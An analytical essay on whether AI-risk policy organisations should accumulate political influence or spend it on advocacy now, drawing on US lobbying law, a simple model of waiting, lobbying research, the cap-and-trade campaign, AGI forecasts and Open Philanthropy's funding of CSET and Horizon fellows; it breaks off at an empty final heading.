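# Whether AI policy organisations should build political influence for later or use it now

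## What it means to save or spend political influence

AI policy organisations are groups, mostly nonprofits, that try to get governments to manage the effects of artificial intelligence. Some focus on discrimination or privacy, and others on severe harms from future systems, up to extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills all humans. The groups worried about extinction risk are young, and many depend on a few donors. Since about 2017, they have disagreed about when to start asking for laws.

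An AI policy organisation with ten staff, good relations with a handful of congressional offices and enough money for two years could ask those offices now to sponsor a bill requiring, say, outside audits of the largest AI models. If an office agrees, the group has a sponsor and will probably have to fight the companies the bill would regulate. If every office declines, the group has used up some goodwill and learned how much influence it has. Alternatively, it could wait to ask until it has twenty friendly offices or until an accident has made Congress want a bill. Meanwhile, it could publish research that congressional staff come to rely on and help a former employee get a committee job, though its money would run down whether it waited or not.

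An AI policy organisation has to decide what to do with its political influence, meaning its accumulated ability to change what officials do. Under a power-first strategy, it gathers money, posts, contacts and reputation now to use on policy later. An organisation with an advocacy-first strategy uses whatever influence it has to ask lawmakers or the public for specific action now.

Carrick Flynn, who recruited staff for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, made the clearest early case for building influence first in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017), a post now labelled "No longer endorsed". Flynn argued that nobody yet knew whether governments should fund a national AI laboratory, tighten intellectual property law or make developers strictly liable for accidents. A wrong guess would be hard to undo, since it is difficult to pass the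 exact opposite of a law one has just lobbied for. So he thought most people who wanted to help should build their skills and take influential positions, especially in the US federal government, while a few researchers worked out what to ask for. He expected that the time for action might be very short, and he wanted many people already in place when it came. Political scientists would call such a moment a policy window, when a law that was previously out of reach can pass.

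Eight years later, Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington lobbying group, argued against waiting in *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025). He rejected three reasons people give for delay: nobody is sure which policies would help, the movement has not learned how to lobby, and it lacks senior politicians. He rejected the first most firmly, and thought it was already clear that a developer should have to check with someone else, such as an auditor, an insurer or a regulator, before deploying a billion-dollar model. He also estimated that the field had three researchers for every advocate working on US policy, and thought the ratio should be reversed.

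Part of the disagreement comes from when people were writing. Flynn wrote five years before ChatGPT, when few people had drafted any AI safety law. According to Green-Lowe, as late as 2021 Luke Muehlhauser of the foundation Open Philanthropy saw no consensus even on whether speeding up AI was good or bad; by 2023 Muehlhauser tentatively favoured some specific policies. The rest of the disagreement is about how sure advocates must be of a policy before asking for it, and how much time is left.

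In practice most organisations mix the two strategies, and the labels describe where they put most of their effort. Flynn made an exception for "a few robust recommendations" that advocates could press at once. Even CAIP, the leading advocate of acting now, spent much of its time preparing for later. Green-Lowe, answering a reader's comment, said its strategy was primarily to get legislation ready, talk to people about it and prepare for a crisis. CAIP also urged Congress to pass its bills immediately, but Green-Lowe was "not especially optimistic" that Congress would.

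### What happens to influence when a group uses it

The terms "save" and "spend" fit money well, since a dollar paid to a lobbyist in March can't be used again in April. Money can also buy other kinds of influence. Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI, and Campos and Schiff describe the resulting dispute in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. Critics say the grant sped up AI development, while defenders say OpenAI would have raised the money anyway and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy more say over safety there. Unspent money is also at risk if it has only been promised. Campos and Schiff point to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire whose fall showed the danger of a movement relying on a few rich people.

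Allies in government can usually use the influence of their posts without losing them. A committee staffer who drafts an audit requirement keeps the job, perhaps with a better chance of promotion. But allies eventually leave their posts whether or not they have used them. Elections remove members of Congress and their staff, a new president replaces appointees, and people leave for better pay. An ally who waits four years to act may no longer be in office.

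A useful briefing strengthens a group's relationship with a member of Congress, while asking the member to sponsor a contested bill draws on it, because sponsorship brings work and enemies. Bypassing members can damage the relationship more than asking them for help. Green-Lowe thinks advocates made this mistake when they turned to the Biden administration for an executive order on AI instead of finding sponsors from both parties in Congress. One of his readers went further and said the order had created lasting Republican opposition on an issue that had been close to neutral. Green-Lowe attributed the opposition mostly to general hostility to regulation and to Biden, and said Republican staffers he met in 2025 were still open to reducing catastrophic risks. Nobody measured the order's effect, so this is a disagreement between two participants, but it does show how the same act can gain a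 group influence with one party and lose it with the other.

A reputation for expertise grows with use as long as the advice is good. A staffer who gets a correct and prompt answer will call again, while an expert nobody has consulted has no standing to save. Exaggeration or a plain mistake can quickly undo that reputation. So can appearing to gather power, and Ngo (2024) argues in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* that the resulting damage to reputation adds up over time.

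Public support is the form of political influence least like money in a bank account, because a group gains it by asking for it. Campos and Schiff retell the example of Henry Spira, an American animal welfare campaigner with very little money. Spira gained bargaining power by running advertisements and demonstrations against companies such as Revlon, then used it in talks with the companies' employees until the companies changed their practices. He did not have to save up influence first. However, his targets sold to the public and feared bad publicity, and a senator from a safe seat may have less to fear from it.

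Public campaigns also affect groups other than the one that runs them. In what sociologists call the radical flank effect, the presence of radicals can make officials more willing to deal with moderates, or it can discredit the moderates along with the radicals. Campos and Schiff note that researchers have found both. A group's growth or campaigns can also prompt opponents to organise, which is known as counter-mobilisation, leaving the group with more supporters but stronger opposition.

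Volunteers drift away if nobody gives them anything to do, so an organisation whose main asset is cash has more reason to wait than one whose main asset is a list of volunteers.

### What US law allows each kind of organisation

Three legal forms come up repeatedly in American AI politics, and the choice of form partly settles how much advocacy an organisation can do.

A 501(c)(3) is a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, it may do only limited lobbying and may not support or oppose any candidate for office. Lobbying means contacting legislators about legislation, urging the public to contact them, or advocating for or against a bill.

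How much lobbying is too much depends on which test applies. Under the default test the IRS, the federal tax agency, asks whether lobbying is a "substantial part" of the charity's activities, and it looks at staff and volunteer time as well as money. There is no fixed line. Courts have accepted lobbying at between 5 and 20 percent of a charity's spending, according to Chung (2024), in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a guide for members of Congress. A charity can instead choose a test that counts only spending. It may then spend on lobbying, free of tax:

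- 20 percent of its first $500,000 of yearly expenditure,
- 15 percent of the next $500,000,
- 10 percent of the next $500,000,
- 5 percent of everything above that, up to a total lobbying allowance of $1 million.

A charity may spend at most a quarter of its allowance on appeals to the public. If the ten-person group spends $2 million a year, its allowance is $100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $25,000 = $250,000, of which $62,500 may pay for public appeals. The allowance reaches its $1 million ceiling when a charity spends $17 million a year. A charity pays a 25 percent tax on lobbying spending above these limits, and it loses its tax exemption if that spending normally exceeds 150 percent of the allowance. Chung cites a 2012 estimate that under 2 percent of eligible charities had chosen this option.

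These limits do not apply to much of what a power-first organisation does. Lobbying generally does not include nonpartisan research, testimony that a legislature has officially requested, or contact with executive agencies about matters other than legislation. A charity can also discuss broad social issues in public, though a court has held that appeals to the public can be lobbying even when they do not name a bill. The ten-person group could therefore lobby for its audit bill as a 501(c)(3), but lobbying could not be its main work.

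Private foundations, the charities through which rich donors often give, face a stricter rule. They generally pay a 20 percent tax on any lobbying expenditure, and a further 100 percent if they fail to correct it in time. This gives them a legal reason to prefer research to lobbying, whatever they think about when to use influence.

A 501(c)(4) is a social welfare organisation. The IRS allows it to make lobbying its primary activity and to do some election work, as long as election work is not its primary activity. Its donors cannot deduct their gifts. Organisations often run a charity and a 501(c)(4) side by side, and the Supreme Court pointed to this arrangement in 1983 when it upheld the limit on charities' lobbying. A charity that loses its status through excessive lobbying cannot afterwards qualify as a 501(c)(4).

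A super PAC is a political committee that exists to spend on elections. Under the Federal Election Commission (FEC) guidance *Registering as a Super PAC*, it may take unlimited contributions from individuals, companies and unions, but it may not give to federal candidates or coordinate its communications with them. The FEC's *Coordinated communications* defines coordination as acting in cooperation or consultation with a campaign, or at its request or suggestion. An advertisement counts as coordinated only if it meets three conditions, which concern who paid, what it contains, and what contact the payer had with the campaign. A super PAC may still act on what a candidate posts on a public website. The FEC has left a larger gap by letting outside groups coordinate with candidates on door-to-door canvassing. The Campaign Legal Center's *New Lawsuit Challenges Illegal FEC Opinion That Greenlights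 Coordinated Spending on Canvassing* argues that the opinion allowing this is unlawful.

### Timing, audience and size of demand

People who argue about power-first and advocacy-first strategies often treat three separate choices as one: whether to act now or later, whether to address insiders or the public, and whether to ask for modest or far-reaching changes.

The work that led to the Biden executive order of October 2023 was immediate, aimed at insiders and modest in its demands. The order required some developers to report the results of safety tests, but, as Green-Lowe points out, a company could report that its model looked dangerous and release it anyway. One of his readers still valued the order for widening the Overton window, the range of proposals that politicians can support without seeming extreme. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter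 calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. The letter was just as immediate, but it was public and its demand was far-reaching. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, issued a one-sentence statement that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority. The statement was frank about the danger but did not call for any law.

A group can wait to use its political influence without hiding its reasons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) openly warned for years that AI could kill everyone, but it did technical research and left lobbying to others. A group can also press an official for a rule this month while citing a milder concern than the one that motivates its staff. Waiting can mean missing a policy window, while a group that conceals its reasons may lose an official's trust when those reasons come out, however good its timing was.

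### From the first large grants to the 2026 midterms

- 2015–2016: Elon Musk gave $10 million to the newly founded Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, began its AI risk programme in 2016 and, by Campos and Schiff's count, had made $330 million in grants by 2023.
- 2017–2022: Advice to aspiring policy workers favoured preparation. *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, a career guide, recommended spending the first few years learning and meeting key people "rather than pushing for a specific proposal". Donors paid for fellowships that placed technical experts in Washington.
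- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI became a subject for ordinary politics.
- 2023: The pause letter and the extinction statement made news around the world. Open Philanthropy rapidly increased its policy grants, and CAIP began lobbying Congress.
- 2024: California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. MIRI turned from technical research to broader outreach. In Britain the campaign group ControlAI took its case directly to members of Parliament.
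- 2025: President Trump revoked Biden's executive order. CAIP ran short of money and appealed for donations, and Green-Lowe's *An Activist View of AI Governance* opened with that appeal. California enacted a narrower law, SB 53. Technology investors and safety advocates set up rival super PACs.
- 2026: In Washington the argument turned to preemption, a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject, while the super PACs spent on the campaign for the midterm elections of 3 November.

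## When waiting pays and when it does not

The ten-person group that wants an audit bill could ask its friendly offices to sponsor it this year, or spend the year making more friends and ask next year. A small calculation helps to show what the choice depends on. Call everything the group has today one unit of political influence, and call what that unit would achieve this year one unit of results. Four numbers then determine what the same influence would be worth after a year's wait:

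- **g** is growth, the influence the group adds in a year of hiring, meetings and research.
- **d** is decay, the share it loses as contacts change jobs and allies lose elections.
- **h** is the chance that the opportunity to act closes during the year, perhaps because Congress passes a rival law or because companies have already released the systems that the audits were for.
- **e** is what a unit of influence achieves next year compared with this year. It is above 1 if, say, researchers have worked out a better bill or Congress has become more interested.

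Waiting multiplies the value of the group's influence by

W = (1 + g)(1 − d)(1 − h)e

and the group should wait if W is above 1. Nobody has measured these numbers for an AI policy organisation, so the figures here are only illustrative. With g = 30%, d = 15%, h = 20% and e = 1.1, W is 1.30 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 1.1, or about 0.97, and the group should ask now. If h is 10% instead, W is about 1.09 and it should wait. Few people could say with confidence whether the chance of closing is 10 or 20 percent, yet that difference is enough to reverse the advice. Both results are also close to 1, so a group with these numbers would lose little by choosing wrongly.

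### When using influence leaves some of it behind

The formula counts all influence as gone once it is used, but a group can keep some of its contacts and reputation. Let r be the share of influence that survives use. A group that asks now gets one unit of results this year and can use what remains next year, for a total of 1 + rW. A group that waits gets W. Waiting therefore produces more only if W(1 − r) is greater than 1.

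If r is 0.3, waiting is better only if W exceeds about 1.43. The group with W = 1.09, which was going to wait, now does better by asking at once, because that yields 1 + 0.3 × 1.09, or about 1.33, compared with 1.09 from waiting. When r reaches 1, as it might for expert briefings or a public campaign that recruits more supporters than it tires out, waiting is never better.

This result depends heavily on the two-year limit. A group that waits until next year also gets 30 percent of its influence back, but only in a third year, which the sum leaves out. With the third year included, asking now yields 1.44 and waiting one year yields 1.45. Over an infinite number of years, r would not affect the comparison, because a year's delay would multiply the whole series of results by W. Recovered influence is therefore a strong reason to act now only for a group that faces a deadline, such as the ten-person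 group, which has money for two years.

### Diminishing returns, thresholds and opponents

So far the best plan has been to use all the influence in one year or the other, because we assumed that twice the influence gets twice the results. That is unlikely, since the first few meetings with a committee's staff matter more than the fortieth. Suppose instead that results rise with the square root of influence, so that a group needs four times the influence to achieve twice as much, and that used influence does not recover. With the same example numbers, the best plan is to use 54% of the influence this year if h is 20%, and 48% if h is 10%. The disputed guess about h reversed the answer before, but now it changes the share used this year by only six percentage points. Diminishing returns are therefore a good reason for most organisations to use some influence now and save some for later.

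Waiting can pay when a bill needs a set number of votes. A US Senate bill usually needs 60 votes to end debate, so one with 55 supporters is usually blocked, just like one with 30. A group that could reach 60 next year has reason to hold back this year. However, it may not know how many votes it has until it asks for them.

Counter-mobilisation can favour either acting now or waiting, depending on what provokes the opponents. If they organise because they see the group growing, each unit of influence will meet more resistance next year. Cutting e from 1.1 to 0.95 lowers W in the more patient example from 1.09 to 0.94, so the group should act before its opponents are ready. If they organise because of the campaign itself, r falls and may become negative, since a failed bill can make next year's work harder for both the group and its allies. With r at −0.2, waiting is better whenever W is above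 0.83, as it is even in the first example.

### The patient side of the argument

The most developed case for waiting concerns charitable giving. Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, studied "patient philanthropy", which means investing money for a long time before giving it away. In its introduction to the interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’*, the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours calculated that $1,000 growing at 5 percent a year would become about $125,000 in one century and $17 million in two centuries.

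The argument depends on other donors as well as on compound growth, and most of them would rather see results soon. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), Trammell argued that a patient donor must consider how his own spending schedule affects theirs. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021), he found that in a variety of circumstances patient funders do best to invest everything for a substantial time. The length of time depends on what they want to fund. Answering a reader, Trammell guessed about fifty years for a narrow cause with one other, impatient funder of the same size, and said it might be a thousand years for a donor trying to raise human consumption in general. He added that a thousand-year fund would probably not last that long, even though the policy had the highest expected value.

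Diminishing returns soften this advice as they did for the ten-person group. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* gives a formula, which goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey in 1928, for the share of a fund to spend in each period:

share = (iη − i + δ) / η

Here i is the return on investment, δ is the rate at which the donor discounts later results, and η measures how quickly extra spending loses its value. When η is 1, the share equals δ, so a donor who discounts by 20 percent a year because the opportunity may close would spend about a fifth of the fund every year, whatever its investments earned.

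One objection to patient philanthropy is that the recipients can invest too. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (2025) describes a donor giving $10 billion to poor people, who put it in an index fund that returns 7 percent a year. After a century they would have $8.68 trillion. A political donor can do something similar by funding an organisation that builds its own influence.

A larger objection is that the present may be an unusually good time to act. The philosopher William MacAskill rejected this claim in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* He defined an influential time as one when direct spending does a great deal of expected good, and identified two views on which the present would qualify. On the Time of Perils view, humanity is passing through a period of exceptional danger and will be much safer afterwards. On the Value Lock-in view, the values that will guide the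 long-run future are about to become fixed.

Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* gives MacAskill's two main arguments against the claim. The base-rate argument is that if a vast number of people will ever live, it would be a remarkable coincidence for those alive today to be among the most influential. The inductive argument is that people's knowledge has improved over time, so past experience suggests that later generations will have better opportunities. One reply to the base-rate argument is that people who live early have more future ahead of them to affect, so not everyone had the same chance of being among the most influential. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), MacAskill guessed that many longtermists he knew (people who give great weight to the far future) disagreed with him and put the chance that this was the most influential century above 30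 percent.

An AI policy group doesn't have to settle that argument, because it is comparing this year with next year. Someone who doubts that this is the most important century in history may still think the next three years are the best time to regulate AI.

The group's contacts also fade unless somebody keeps them up, whereas an invested fund can grow without any work from its owner. At the first example's decay rate and chance of closing, influence would have to grow by 34 percent a year for waiting to break even. Asking for something also produces information that an investor doesn't get from spending money, because a senator who refuses usually gives a reason. Perhaps most importantly, the other funders Trammell considers are paying for the same good as the patient donor. But the others trying to influence AI law include the companies it would regulate, and they can lobby during the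 year in which the advocates are saving their influence.

### Reputation, windows and lobbying outcomes

Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who had worked in the Truman White House, argued in *Presidential Power* (1960) that presidents get their way mainly by persuading people. Officials decide how far to go along with a president partly by looking at how skilfully he has used his advantages before and what happened to those who refused him. Neustadt called this the president's professional reputation. A president gives officials little reason to fear crossing him if he never presses an advantage, and he looks weak if he presses one and loses. In the terms used here, r depends on whether the group wins. That would favour starting with a request it can probably win, though the comparison is loose because a nonprofit has no veto and can't appoint anyone.

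John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) introduced the idea of a policy window. Kingdon thought that officials' attention to a problem, specialists' work on solutions, and the political mood usually develop separately. A window opens when they come together, perhaps after an accident or an election, and closes when attention moves elsewhere. Advocates can use the window to present a proposal as a solution to the current problem, but they will probably be too late if they start drafting it only when the window opens.

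The chance of a policy window can make waiting much more attractive for a group that is prepared to use it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that next year brings a window in which influence achieves five times as much as usual. Then e is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5, or 1.4, and W in the first example rises from 0.97 to 1.24. To get the fivefold gain, the group must recognise the window and have a proposal ready, which may be hard if it has never asked for anything before.

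The best evidence on how often lobbying succeeds comes from *Lobbying and Policy Change* by Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2008). Earlier research tended to study famous fights, so the researchers sampled organisations from lobbying disclosure reports, giving more weight to the more active ones. They asked a lobbyist at each organisation to name the last federal issue he or she had worked on. This produced 98 issues, some as large as trade with China and others as obscure as Medicaid payments to social workers in nursing homes. Between 1999 and 2002 they interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, identified 214 competing sides, and followed each issue for about four years.

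Policy stayed the same on almost seven in ten issues after the first two-year Congress, and on six in ten after four years. When policy did change over the four years, large changes were more than twice as common as modest ones. Lobbying on 62 of the issues went on for at least six years. An organisation with funding for two years should therefore expect its first attempt to fail, and may not last long enough to make a second.

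The side with more of a given resource won about half the time (52 percent for lobbying spending and 47 percent for campaign contributions). The published edition of *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) attributes less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure to resources. Having allies in the middle ranks of government, such as committee chairs and department officials, was one of the few advantages correlated with winning, but the correlation was below 0.2. Allies in the White House or the party leadership showed no consistent benefit, often because the other side had them too.

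Money can still make a difference in politics. Baumgartner and colleagues think that the weak relationship between resources and outcomes comes largely from competition. When one side gathered resources, the other usually did too. The correlation between the two sides' resources was 0.44 on issues where nothing changed and 0.40 where something did. On the 12 issues where the side seeking change was far richer, it won a change on five. Where the defenders of existing policy were far richer, change happened on only one issue in seven. A big lead seems to help, though these numbers are very small, and most groups that save up will find that their opponents have been saving too.

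The study covered mostly congressional issues from 25 years ago, and it could not show what would have happened if any one group had lobbied earlier or later. It still gives some support to putting people into mid-level government posts, and rather less to building a large cash reserve. It also suggests that groups should count blocked bills among their achievements. Yackee (2010) pointed out in a review that the study's definition of influence includes stopping unwanted changes. Existing policy is easier to defend than to change, which makes it harder for an AI safety group to get its first law passed but will help the group protect that law afterwards.

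### The American cap-and-trade campaign

Environmentalists faced a similar choice before they tried to pass a US cap-and-trade law in 2009 and 2010. Such a law limits total greenhouse gas emissions, lowers the limit over time, and lets companies trade permits to emit. To prepare for the 2008 election, large environmental groups joined more than two dozen company chiefs in the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), which worked out a detailed plan. The House of Representatives passed a bill by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009. The Senate never voted on a cap-and-trade bill, and its Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up trying to pass one in July 2010.

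*Naming the Problem* (Skocpol 2013) blamed insider bargaining. The environmentalists expected the companies to bring Republican votes, and they had spent years cultivating the Republican senator John McCain, who had sponsored earlier climate bills. "We invested a lot in John McCain," one of them told Skocpol. McCain then faced a primary challenge from the right and withdrew his support, as did every other Republican senator. Here d was close to 100 percent, and years of work with McCain came to nothing because he was afraid of his own voters.

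Skocpol compared this campaign with the one for health insurance reform, which succeeded in March 2010. Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups, raised $47 million over about two years. It began organising in early 2008, with a plan for all fifty states, and asked its main members to contribute staff as well as money. When Democrats lost a crucial Senate seat in January 2010, its local groups kept pressing members of Congress to pass the bill. Climate campaigners spent more; one of their organisations alone had $80–100 million a year, but spent most of it on advertising. Another, Clean Energy Works, sent out about 200 field organisers, but only after the House had voted.

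Both campaigns had built influence before they used it, so the comparison is poor evidence on whether to act now or later. It is better evidence on what kind of influence to build. Health reformers had organised voters in the districts of wavering members, whereas climate campaigners had mostly organised executives, who could sit in USCAP while their trade associations lobbied against the bill. The comparison also covers only two cases, and they differed in other ways. Health reform had been a Democratic priority for decades, and it promised benefits that voters could easily understand.

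The replies to Skocpol were partly about timing. Eric Pooley, a journalist who had joined the Environmental Defense Fund, a USCAP member, wrote in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed* that the 2008 election had created a temporary opportunity, and that there had been no time to build a grassroots movement first. In his view, the plan was sound but its execution failed. Joe Romm, a climate blogger, thought the biggest strategic mistake concerned Senate procedure. Reid had considered using budget reconciliation, which needs only 51 votes, and Romm wrote in Grist that the head of the Environmental Defense Fund and a USCAP executive had talked Reid out of it.

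Skocpol replied in Grist's *Learning from the cap-and-trade debate* that the bill had never come so close to passing. In April 2009, three months after Obama took office, more than two dozen Democratic senators had voted to rule out passing climate legislation with 51 votes. This is strong evidence against Romm's version, and it weakens Pooley's too. If so many Democrats had already rejected the easier way to pass a bill, its chances were worse than the campaigners believed. Skocpol wanted reformers to spend the following years building alliances for the next opportunity, perhaps in 2017. David Roberts, another Grist writer, largely accepted her diagnosis. But according to Columbia Journalism Review, he doubted that a broader coalition would be enough without changes to Senate rules such as the filibuster.

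The failed push may also have left climate campaigners worse off. Skocpol thought it had done much to provoke and organise their opponents, including the conservative Tea Party movement, which helped elect a hostile House in November 2010. That would make r negative. But the bill was probably only one cause of the backlash. By her own account, denial of climate change had been rising among Republicans since 2007, and the Tea Party was also angry about health reform and government spending.

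Waiting for a better moment had a drawback in climate policy that it did not have in health care. Bill McKibben, the founder of the climate group 350.org, pointed out in Grist's *Beyond baby steps* that a small carbon price achieves less after a decade or two of delay. For problems that get worse with time, e can fall below 1 even as the politics improve.

The next major opportunity came in 2022, when Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which relied largely on clean energy subsidies. Both sides could find support in it. Washington Monthly stressed that business was divided, which muted the opposition. The Nation argued against dismissing the role of the Green New Deal, a left-wing climate programme with an activist movement behind it. The writer Matthew Yglesias scorned such activism, and in *What is the climate left doing?* he traced it to the wrong lessons drawn from 2010. The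 Act passed thirteen years after the House vote, and an organisation worried about AI may not be able to wait that long.

### AI forecasts and the chance of closing

How much time AI policy groups have depends partly on when AI systems will be able to do most skilled work, and forecasters disagree about this by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in June 2026. Its median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median forecast was 2050. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI would have to do better than a professional in the top tenth of their occupation, in every mainly non-physical occupation.

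The AI Futures Project, best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AGI to arrive much earlier. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* estimates that the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would take, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, which means it grows six- to eightfold in a year. The estimate comes mostly from software tasks, and using it to date AGI requires a further judgement about how long the tasks have to be.

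Turning a forecast into a value of h requires deciding what would close the opportunity. Suppose it closes when AGI arrives, and that the chance of arrival is the same every year. The institute's figures imply roughly a 40 percent chance of arrival by 2050, or about 2 percent a year. The shorter forecasts in the table illustrate the AI Futures view but are not that group's own figures. The other numbers come from the first example.

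| Forecast | h per year | W |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance within 3 years | 21% | 0.96 |
| Even chance within 4 years | 16% | 1.02 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | 2% | 1.19 |

On these numbers, organisations should use their influence now if they think AGI is more likely than not to arrive within about three and a half years, and otherwise wait. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress, which is a reason to think 2 percent is too low.

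The opportunity could also close well before AGI. A law takes time to pass and come into force, which is why Green-Lowe reasons from the legislative calendar. A friendly majority can also disappear at the next election. Adding a 10 percent yearly chance of losing that majority raises the panel's h from 2 to about 12 percent and lowers W to 1.07. But rapid progress might frighten legislators into action, so a forecast of rapid progress, which raises h, could also raise e.

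Even for a group that fully accepts the panel's long forecast and ignores elections, W is only 1.19. If the group has two years of funding and recovers 30 percent of the influence it uses, it still does better by asking now.

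## Placing experts in Washington before asking for laws

The ten-person group has to ask now because its money will run out in two years. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had no such deadline. From 2019 it paid for think tanks and fellowships that put people with technical knowledge close to American officials, when Congress had little interest in regulating AI. This is the clearest example in AI policy of building influence before using it, and it has run long enough to have some results.

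### What the money paid for

Most of the money went to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that Open Philanthropy paid Georgetown University to create. RAND, a much older think tank, received grants for work on AI and biosecurity. The nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service places technical experts in government offices and think tanks for a year or two.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
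|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | $55 million over five years | Launch |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8 million | General support |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38.9 million over three years | General support |
| 2022 | Horizon fellowship | Nearly $3 million | First group of fellows |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Risks from advanced AI |
| May 2023 | RAND | $10 million | Biosecurity |
| 2023 | Horizon | $11.8 million | Paid by Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation |

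These grants total about $132 million. The CSET figures come from Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. The RAND figures and the amount of the first Horizon grant come from Politico's investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), and the last figure comes from tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

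Open Philanthropy's published reasons for the 2019 grant closely resemble Flynn's argument for preparing first. It expected demands for government action to become more frequent as AI improved. Whether such action helped or hurt would depend on details nobody could yet foresee, so it wanted officials to have good advisers when the time came. It also hoped CSET would train people for important policy jobs. It listed as a risk of the grant that CSET might draw attention to AI and bring on regulation, which it wrote "could be premature and might be harmful at this time". Critics later accused the foundation of pushing Washington to regulate.

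The plan relied heavily on Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. He left for the Biden White House in March 2021, but Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $38.9 million five months later. Matheny later became chief executive of RAND, and Open Philanthropy let him decide how to spend both of its 2023 grants there. A funder therefore doesn't always lose out when an ally changes jobs, since Open Philanthropy still had CSET and now had an ally running a larger think tank.

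### From a fellowship to a finished draft

The strategy depends on a shortage of experts in government. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, reports that under 1 percent of AI PhD graduates go into government, where hiring is slow and pay is low. It also quotes Republican senator Ted Cruz saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI. An office where nobody understands AI has to rely on lobbyists or whoever else offers to explain it.

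In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Horizon co-founder Remco Zwetsloot recalled that while hiring for CSET, he met people who knew the technology well but were risky to hire because they had never worked in policy. Horizon gives such people about ten weeks of part-time training in how Washington works. They then talk to interested offices, and if both sides agree, Horizon pays the fellow's salary. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people working in Congress or federal agencies.

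A congressional office gets an expert for free, and the fellow gets a year or two to learn who makes decisions and earn colleagues' trust. The office may then offer a permanent job. In 2023 most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000. Zwetsloot wanted pay high enough that people could afford to apply, but not so high that it attracted those who would never accept a government salary afterwards. When Horizon had placed a little over 50 fellows, Founders Pledge found that everyone who had finished the programme was still in policy or public service. Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on their careers, and people willing to take a Washington fellowship might have found policy jobs anyway.

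An adviser is most useful when attention suddenly turns to their subject and somebody needs a written proposal. In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, already had a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI. He claimed to have shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, according to an email that Politico obtained. In September he testified to a Senate subcommittee about extreme risks. Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican, said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

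Kingdon would have recognised this method of preparing for a brief opportunity to legislate. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, one of the method's main critics and a computer scientist who had co-written the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, also thought the opportunity could be brief. He told Politico that Congress might give AI "one shot" and then stop paying attention, but he saw this as a reason to object to the method. He feared that if advisers filled that opportunity with talk of extinction, Congress would never get to the discrimination and other harms that existing systems were already causing.

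### Expertise without a policy line

Horizon denies that it is trying to get any particular law passed. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon takes no policy positions, teaches none to its fellows, and refuses money from donors who seem to want specific policy outcomes. He said that each fellow and their host organisation decide together what the fellow works on. Fellows' work has included auditing AI tools for fairness, studying biotechnology research in Russia, and helping to run the government's programme of free home COVID tests.

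Some evidence fits this account less well. Politico found a document, last updated by Open Philanthropy in August 2022, that said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks. It also welcomed "ideological diversity" and did not require any particular worldview, and Horizon says it does not screen for beliefs about AI risk. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* cited a Horizon profile that praised a fellow's work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. But the committee may have wanted her to do that work, and the Examiner also found fellows who had published essays against heavy regulation and the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

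A donor can influence policy through a programme like this without giving anyone instructions, by deciding which subjects to fund. People who choose to specialise in AI or biosecurity are probably more worried about those subjects than most congressional staff. Fellows also make friends with each other and may later hire one another.

Still, if Horizon is as neutral as it claims, its fellows' political influence is not Open Philanthropy's to use later. A fellow who concludes that AI needs less regulation will advise a senator accordingly, and Horizon has promised not to interfere. Open Philanthropy would be betting that better-informed officials will tend to agree with it. That is reasonable for a donor confident of being right, but it gives the donor much less control than a lobbying budget would.

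### What Politico found in 2023

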